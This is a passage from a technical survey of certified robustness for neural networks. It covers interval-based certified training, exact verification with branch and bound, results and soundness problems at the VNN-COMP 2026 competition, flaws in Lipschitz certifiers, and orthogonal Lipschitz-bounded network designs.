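The success of interval training is surprising because tighter relaxations generally certify more inputs on any given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with each of five relaxations and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. They also scored each relaxation's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of radii.

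| Relaxation used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals only for unstable neurons and keeps the exact equations elsewhere. CROWN-IBP finds the limits of the inner neurons with intervals, then bounds the output with a CROWN pass.

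The comparison between hBox and IBP is the most informative because hBox is provably tighter on every network, so it can certify any weights that IBP can. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for IBP, yet training with hBox gave a worse result. Jovanović and colleagues concluded that the tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise, and identified two properties, continuity and sensitivity, that could explain why.

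A loss is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. CROWN's loss is discontinuous because CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU from below by z ≥ 0 when the interval extends further below zero than above it, and by z ≥ h otherwise. Suppose the margin is 0.25 + relu(x + b), with x between −1 and 1. If b is −0.01, CROWN uses z ≥ 0 and finds the true minimum, 0.25. If b is 0.01, it uses z ≥ h and the bound drops to 0.25 − 0.99 = −0.74, although the true minimum is still 0.25. Training follows the gradient, which does not reflect such jumps. CROWN-IBP and hBox are also discontinuous.

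Wong and Kolter's relaxation avoids the jumps, since its slope u/(u − ℓ) changes smoothly with the limits. But its loss is so sensitive to the weights, and curves so sharply as they change, that the gradient predicts it poorly even a short distance away. This is because the slopes are ratios of limits that depend on all the earlier weights, and the slopes of successive layers are multiplied together. Interval arithmetic is also continuous, and it is much less sensitive to the weights.

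These two properties fit the ranking in the table better than tightness does, but they have not led to an easy fix. When Jovanović and colleagues modified relaxations to improve one property, they often made another worse. De Palma notes that tighter relaxations would allow a network to represent more functions, and that researchers have begun to look for ways round the optimisation problem. In 2026 the leading methods for ReLU networks still relied on intervals during training and used the tighter bounds only for verification.

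### Mixing an attack with a bound

Pure interval training restricts the weights so heavily that clean accuracy suffers. More recent methods combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, uses the simplest combination, a weighted average:

L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

L_adv is the loss at the altered image that PGD finds, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives interval training. Useful values can be very small. Melis and colleagues, whose loss has the same structure, tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet. Suppose L_adv is 0.5, L_ver is 20 and α is 0.02. The combined loss is 0.40 + 0.49 = 0.89, and the bound contributes 0.40, almost half, despite its small weight. As training narrows the intervals, the bound's share falls and the attack has more influence.

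The true worst-case loss for this image lies between 0.5 and 20 and may well exceed the combined loss of 0.89. A low combined loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust on this image, and a verifier has to provide the guarantee after training. Most methods in this family use a complete verifier, because interval bounds alone would certify fewer images.

As Melis and colleagues reduced α, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network made fewer mistakes, then fell steeply once the bound influenced training too little to keep the network verifiable. SABR, another method of this kind, makes the same trade-off differently. It runs an attack, draws a box around the altered image that is smaller than the full ball, and computes interval bounds only for that box. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues at small radii, SABR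 generally gave the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy.

### Current results and their cost

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for six networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. All have seven layers, and the wide versions have more neurons per layer. The α,β-CROWN verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

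| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% |

The wide network's lower certified accuracy at 2/255 may be partly due to the verifier timing out on 14% of the images.

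Progress has depended strongly on the radius. At 2/255, the standard network improves on the interval-trained network of 2021 by about 17 points in clean accuracy and 13 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, the corresponding 2021 network already had a clean accuracy of 48.94% and a certified accuracy of 34.97%. Five years of work raised clean accuracy by about eight points and certified accuracy by half a point. Kaulen and colleagues found that well-tuned interval training was still among the best methods at this radius when clean accuracy mattered most.

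Making robustness provable also reduces clean accuracy more at the larger radius. De Palma compared adversarially trained networks with certified networks of the same design and found clean accuracies of 88.23% and 81.55% respectively at 2/255, and 78.16% and 55.13% at 8/255.

The best adversarially trained networks look far more robust than any of these. The highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was about 74% in 2024, roughly twice the certified accuracy in the table. A stronger attack could still lower that 74%, and the network that reached it was much larger than the certified one and trained on generated images as well as real ones. De Palma's two networks of equal size differed by only about five points under attack at 8/255, 41.62% against 36.80%.

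A better verifier would barely improve the results of the certified networks at this radius. α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the images undecided for the standard network at 8/255, so even a perfect verifier could not raise its certified accuracy above 36.83%. The network misclassifies the remaining images, either as they stand or after some permitted change. Any large improvement has to come from the network's training or design.

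The gap does not prove that high accuracy and provable robustness are incompatible. Jovanović and colleagues cite a theorem that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, though the theorem does not establish whether training can find such networks. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at 8/255, because SortNet, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant, has reached 40.39% certified accuracy there.

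### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate, so two projects in 2026 used them as teachers for certified ones. Melis and colleagues changed only the attack term of the MTL-IBP loss. MTL-IBP compares the network's output on the altered image with the correct label. Their method, AD-CERT, compares it with the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the unaltered image:

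(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x + δ) + α · L_ver,

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A label rewards ever larger margins, but a teacher sets a finite target. If it gives "frog" a probability of 0.7 and "deer" 0.1, the attack term is lowest when the student's score for "frog" exceeds its score for "deer" by log 7, or about 1.95. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. The student has to see altered images during this process. When they trained students without the interval term and only on unaltered images, accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%.

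AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet, with clean accuracies of 79.21% and 40.06%. Across the two CIFAR-10 radii and TinyImageNet, its certified accuracy averaged 0.37 points above the best earlier results for ReLU networks. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer instead of the teacher's output probabilities. In six training runs at 2/255, it raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

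Melis and colleagues also ran AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 59.80%. But the settings were those they had used for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own average for CC-Dist was more than four points higher than theirs, so much of the gap probably reflects tuning. The MTL-IBP network in the competition table, which was trained without a teacher according to its description, beats both methods at this radius on both measures. A teacher seems to help, other things being equal, but careful tuning can help as much.

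### Tuning and chance

Published results also look better than they should because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on test set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main comparison, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with separate validation images. The networks from the repeated searches almost always had a worse combination of clean and certified accuracy on the test set.

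A network's certified robustness can also depend on the random seed used in training, which determines such things as the starting weights. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped each run at about 99.4% accuracy and gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 test images. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Ten networks trained to detect frost in pictures of Mars varied less, by up to 11.8 points, but this still exceeded 9.85 points, the largest improvement reported in the eleven papers that Le and Cao surveyed. Choosing the seed with the best results was not a dependable remedy. When they split the 100 images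 in half, a network's results on the two halves agreed closely for MNIST but only weakly at some radii for Mars.

These figures overstate the problem for certified training, because all twenty networks had ordinary training. Le and Cao also tested them at radii where the share of certified images was falling steeply. On MNIST the average share fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in the radius at which images could be certified could greatly change a network's result. De Palma's repeated runs better show the variation under certified training. For CC-Dist on CIFAR-10, the 95% confidence interval for average certified accuracy was ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255. Improvements of several points are therefore unlikely to be due to the seed alone. AD-CERT's lead over the competition's MTL-IBP network at 8/255, 35.84% to 35.49%, is small enough to be chance.

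## Exact verification and the reliability of verifiers

When a relaxation gives a bound below zero, the input may still be safe. Exact verification settles the question by removing the approximation. A ReLU that is known to be on or off is linear, so fixing the state of every ReLU leaves an ordinary linear programme. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that, because of this growth, solvers that simply work through the combinations can handle only very small networks in practice.

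### Why the problem is NP-complete

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding a counterexample to a claim about a ReLU network is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network on it. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is also NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network.

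A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can evaluate the clause above:

1 − relu(b − a − c).

This equals 0 when a and c are false and b is true, the only case in which the clause fails, and 1 otherwise. The sum of these values over all clauses equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

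Inputs between 0 and 1 would make the translation incorrect, since setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause equal 1. The network therefore also computes x − relu(2x − 1) for each input x, an expression that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses to turn logical formulas into test networks. For x between 0 and 1, it equals zero only at 0 and 1. The 3-SAT formula then has a solution exactly when some input gives the full total and makes all these extra values zero. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

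The ReLUs make the problem hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without nonlinear functions, the problem reduces to linear programming. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification with ReLUs remains NP-hard even for very narrow networks, by packing all the variables of a formula into the base-4 digits of one number.

Proving robustness means ruling out every counterexample, which *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows is co-NP-complete. A single input is enough to disprove robustness, but most complexity theorists expect that some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness. A verifier's finding that a network is robust is therefore much harder to check than a finding that it is not.

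NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, so that it fixes the state of a ReLU only when necessary. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier exact tools had handled networks with 10 to 20. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original ACAS Xu problems took days or never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the current set, each within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

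### Branch and bound

Most of the leading exact verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is not positive, it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation, and the limits on other neurons may tighten as well. The verifier bounds both subproblems, discards any with a positive bound and splits the rest again. When none are left, it has proved that the margin is positive over the whole set. Once every unstable neuron has been split, no approximation remains, so the process must end, though possibly after an exponential number of splits.

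Suppose that two separate neurons both compute relu(x), and that the margin is

0.4 + relu(x) − relu(x),

with x between −1 and 1. The true margin is always 0.4, but the relaxation treats the neurons separately. At x = 0, it allows the first to return 0 and the second to return 0.5, which gives a margin of −0.1. No choice of slopes improves on this. Now split at x = 0. For positive x both neurons return x, and for negative x both return 0. The margin is 0.4 on each side, and the proof is complete after one split.

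### What the β variables add

In this example, cutting the range of x in half does all the work. In an image classifier with thousands of inputs, the program usually splits on the state of a neuron instead, and a fast backward pass has no natural way to use that information. Suppose the program fixes the first neuron as on, so that its output is x, but leaves everything else as it was. The second neuron still has limits of −1 and 1, and the bound becomes

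0.4 + x − (x + 1)/2 = −0.1 + x/2.

The minimum over the original range is −0.6, which is worse than before the split. It occurs at x = −1, where the first neuron would actually be off.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Kolter co-wrote, restored the missing condition with a multiplier β for each split. If x and β are both at least zero, then −βx cannot be positive, so adding it to a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound. Setting β to 1/2 cancels the term x/2 and brings the bound back to −0.1. The multiplier also tightens the limits of the second neuron, whose input x is at least x − βx. Setting β to 1 gives that input a lower limit of 0, so the second neuron must also be on. It no longer needs its triangle, and the bound rises to 0.4.

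The multipliers also handle contradictory splits. Suppose the program fixes the first neuron as on and the second as off. Only x = 0 is consistent with both, but a pass that ignores the split conditions gives a margin of 0.4 + x and a bound of −0.6. No neurons are left to split, so the verifier could not continue and would no longer be complete. With β = 1 for the first neuron, the bound is 0.4.

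By weak duality, any non-negative values of β give a valid bound, and a few gradient steps improve both β and the slopes α. With the best values, the bound matches that of the linear programme with the split conditions included. It can be tighter than the bound from the usual version, which keeps the limits of the inner neurons fixed. The passes run in parallel on graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues found their method up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver.

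As Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN starts with an attack, because one counterexample ends the search. If the attack finds none, it tries a single bounding pass, and it uses branch and bound only if that fails. For problems with few inputs, such as controlling a small machine, it splits the ranges of the inputs themselves, often choosing the input whose range contributes most to the linear bound. It can process tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

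### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The organisers run each tool on groups of problems called benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table, from Ladner and colleagues, shows seven of the thirteen tools.

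| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it combines many of the established techniques, including α-CROWN's adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It came within 3% of the winner's score.

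The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, and Vibecheck proved 16. But some of these properties allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values, so the result does not mean that VGG-16 is robust at the radii common in research. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. On two vision transformers, which have a more complicated design but fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties in the time allowed.

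Certified training has produced some of the hardest verification problems. When Kaulen tested the six certifiably trained networks from the previous section, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each, which took about 35 days in total. Kaulen then chose 60 problems of varying difficulty for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and the next best tool 20. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck, because better training is of little use if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

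### Wrong answers

A sound verifier should never give a wrong answer, but eight of the thirteen tools had at least one. Agate, an early prototype, had the most, with 955. Its developer attributed many of these to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples, and the competition counts missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems but scored zero because it gave 86 incorrect answers.

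The count can also miss errors, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for the extreme values of the network's output and reports a property as proved if none of the values it finds violates it, a method that its developer calls unsound. It received full marks on two benchmarks and had only two answers counted as incorrect in all.

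The vision transformer benchmark has the same problem. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and placed first. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's additional proofs may be valid, but the competition results provide little evidence either way.

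One way to build tests that catch false proofs is to construct problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark does this by translating 3-SAT formulas into verification problems. It uses 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and two other tools solved all 100.

The other is to plant counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how to train a network to be wrong at chosen points but correct and robust almost everywhere else. Attacks on such a network tend to fail, so the verifier has to go on to its proof stage, where any claim to have proved the property would be false. The original collection has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The 2026 competition used a version with two networks and 60 problems. Vibecheck solved 53 without an error. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed the benchmark, solved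 59 and got the remaining one wrong, its only incorrect answer in the main track. NeuralSAT got eight wrong.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves a theorem about a network that computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0. Rounding can change both the network's scores and the verifier's calculations. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness for their tool on ordinary processors but don't claim it for graphics processors.

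Rounding had also made the competition's rules inconsistent. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the set of permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample overrules any claimed proof. If they violate it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool avoids a penalty, but its answer cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, so borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

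### Bugs in a certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a much simpler kind of program. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. If the margin is larger than its own Lipschitz constant times ε, no change of length ε can reduce it to zero. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable flaws in an existing certifier of this kind, by Leino and colleagues:

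- A bug in the calculation of the Lipschitz constant gave values that were far too small when a layer had small weights.
- The program certified any output in which all the scores were equal, at every radius, although the margin there is zero.
- Rounding could reduce the calculated constant to exactly zero for very small weights.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network becomes no more robust. The program still reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Someone could publish a network altered in this way, and users who checked it with the program would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

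They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions and uses a method that never underestimates the Lipschitz constant, whereas the earlier program's method could underestimate it even without bugs.

The replacement removed rounding from the certifier but not from the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for certified inputs for which the rounded network's answer could still change. He found some, but for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic they appeared only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. His search among ordinary images found none at the usual radii.

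An attacker who controls the weights can do much better. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel this. The change has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times, much as in the subtraction above. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

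Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball, and to require a margin large enough to cover that too. The new certifier rejected every certificate that he had refuted, and certified accuracy fell only slightly except on CIFAR-10. He checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program he tested is a separate Python implementation that has not been formally proved correct.

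### Proofs that another program can check

Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it. That is manageable for a short Lipschitz calculation but daunting for a large branch-and-bound verifier that changes often. The alternative is to check each answer the verifier gives. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of the competition is to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

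For branch and bound, the proof could list the splits and, for each final case, the multipliers that make the bound positive. The checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, the multipliers are feasible and the resulting bounds are above zero, without repeating the search for good splits or multipliers. It could use exact fractions and be small enough to verify formally. Nobody would then have to trust the verifier's code, which would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck that an AI system largely wrote. The proofs could be very long, since the number of cases can grow exponentially. They would also need an allowance for rounding, like Murray's, to apply to the network as a computer runs it.

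## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A verifier analyses a trained network and may take minutes to check an image. Another approach is to design the network so that its scores cannot change quickly around any input. Each certificate then takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division.

### The certificate

Let F be the function that turns an input into its list of scores, and suppose that

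‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs, where the bars denote Euclidean length. The smallest such L is the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the scores. If the top class leads at x by a margin m, no change to the input shorter than m/(L√2) can alter the prediction.

To prove this, suppose that an attacker moves the input by a distance r. The list of scores then moves by at most Lr. Let u be the change in the top class's score and v the change in a rival's score, so the margin over that rival changes by u − v. Since (u − v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²), the size of this change is at most √2·√(u² + v²). The length of the whole change in the scores is at least √(u² + v²) and at most Lr. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·Lr, which is less than m whenever r is less than m/(L√2).

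The √2 comes from the smallest change that makes the two scores equal. If "frog" scores 9 and "deer" scores 5, that change moves both to 7 and has length √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, which is the gap of 4 divided by √2. For an ℓ∞ ball, with L measured in the same norm, the √2 becomes 2.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a bound on L. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but moving the picture a distance of about 0.07 reduces the margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant is at most 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24. By the formula, its margin is about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. Scores have no natural scale, since multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves the certificate unchanged.

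### Bounding the constant layer by layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a finished network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound that is easy to find, because each layer can stretch a distance by at most its own constant. A ReLU layer has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

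In ordinary networks this product is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so their joint constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs the product is about a million, although the joint constant is still 1.

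Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve the length of every vector. A chain of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of their individual constants. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value would also guarantee a bound of 1, but it could shrink other directions badly. If every layer halves a vector, the vector loses 99.9% of its length in ten layers, and the gradients used in training shrink in the same way.

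### A penalty on the weights

Adding a penalty to the loss can keep a weight matrix W close to orthogonal. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues used a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and I is the identity matrix. This penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, each gradient step on the penalty changes a singular value s of W to s + s(1 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

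Repeating these steps to convergence after every training update would take too long, so in practice the weights are only nearly orthogonal. Small errors multiply across layers, so a hundred layers that each have a largest singular value of 1.01 have a combined bound of 2.7, which reduces every certificate by almost two thirds. The certifier has to use a proved upper bound on the network's actual Lipschitz constant, which the flawed program described in the previous section did not do.

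### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used a formula that gives an orthogonal matrix whatever numbers go into it. Training adjusts an unrestricted square matrix B. The layer computes A = B − Bᵀ and uses as its weights

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Exchanging the rows and columns of A reverses all its signs. For any vector v, the product v · Av is therefore equal to its own negative, so it is zero and Av is perpendicular to v. Now take any vector x and let v = (I + A)⁻¹x. Then

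x = v + Av and Qx = v − Av.

By Pythagoras' theorem, v + Av and v − Av both have squared length ‖v‖² + ‖Av‖². Q therefore preserves the length of every vector, which makes it orthogonal. The inverse of I + A always exists, because v + Av is at least as long as v and so is zero only when v is zero.

For instance, if B has rows (3, 0.5) and (1, 7), then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and Q is a rotation by about 53 degrees, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The formula cannot produce a matrix that exactly reverses some vector, as a mirror reflection does. Trockman and Kolter tried adding fixed sign changes, which make such matrices possible, but found no improvement.

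Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal. With 64 channels (numbers per pixel), a picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 65,536 numbers, and inverting a matrix with that many rows and columns at every step is impractical. Trockman and Kolter first apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of waves. A convolution whose filter wraps around the edges of the picture acts on each wave separately and mixes only its channels. The large matrix splits into 1,024 matrices of 64 by 64, and the layer applies the Cayley transform to each. In tests with 32-bit arithmetic, the layers that did not reduce the number of channels preserved lengths to within one part in 100,000.

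On CIFAR-10, Trockman and Kolter's network classified 75.33% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 59.16% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The best earlier orthogonal convolution scored 75.11% and 58.29%. Methods that only keep the Lipschitz constant below 1, without exact orthogonality, were often one or two points behind. Trockman and Kolter suggested that controlling the Lipschitz constant might matter more than orthogonality.

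### An optimiser that stays on the orthogonal matrices

The Cayley transform runs inside the network throughout training. The alternative is to start with orthogonal weights and change the optimiser so that they remain orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to W, which generally destroys orthogonality. Multiplying W by a small rotation preserves it. If G is the gradient of the loss, the optimiser computes S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2 and updates

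W ← W · exp(−ηS),

where η is the step size and exp(A) is the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on. S changes sign when its rows and columns are exchanged, just like A in the Cayley transform, and the exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal.

Calculating the exponential in full takes a lot of computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observed in *LipNeXt* that large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the series are enough. For a rotation of 0.01 radians, the first three terms lengthen a vector by about one part in a billion. These errors add up over many steps, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

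According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found an update of this kind that works directly on convolution filters. Standard attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues therefore combine neighbouring pixels by shifting a quarter of the channels by one pixel between multiplications by orthogonal matrices. The shifted channels are divided among four directions. Shifting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues proved that the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length are shifts, with or without a change of sign. Without the shifts, the network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

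### Losses that enlarge the margin

Useful certificates also require large margins, so the loss has to reward them. Trockman and Kolter used a hinge loss, which for each rival class is

max(0, √2·Lε − margin over that rival).

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the target margin is 0.71. A margin of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.41, and the loss is zero for margins above 0.71. Raising ε gives larger certificates but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

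Another option keeps the usual loss but subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a constant t, called the temperature. The offset makes the loss behave as if the correct class had a smaller lead. *LiST* points out that dividing by t is equivalent to multiplying the Lipschitz constant by 1/t, so a small t lets the network reduce its loss without wide margins. Brau and colleagues report that a larger t increases certified accuracy at large radii but again lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

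Leino and colleagues add an extra class that stands for "not certified". Its score is the second-highest score among the original classes plus √2·Lε, so the top class scores higher than it exactly when the prediction is certified at radius ε. Training with the usual loss on the enlarged set of classes then directly encourages certified predictions.

These losses differ mainly in which images get the largest margins. No classifier can give every image a wide margin, because the certified radii of two images from different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Otherwise, some point between the images would need two different predictions. One recent loss therefore reduces the reward for images whose margins are already well above the target, so that training concentrates on the others.

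### Results at larger scale

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from Hu and colleagues. AOL rescales the weights to keep the Lipschitz constant at most 1, and BRONet, from 2025, uses orthogonal convolutions. Some of the networks were also trained on pictures from an image generator.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
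|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Cayley | 68 million | yes | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
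| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These figures are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results in earlier sections. An ℓ2 change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale, while an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to eight steps.

How a network imposes the constraint seems to matter less than the rest of its design. The Cayley layers of 2021 come within a point of BRONet at every radius when used in a newer network with generated images.

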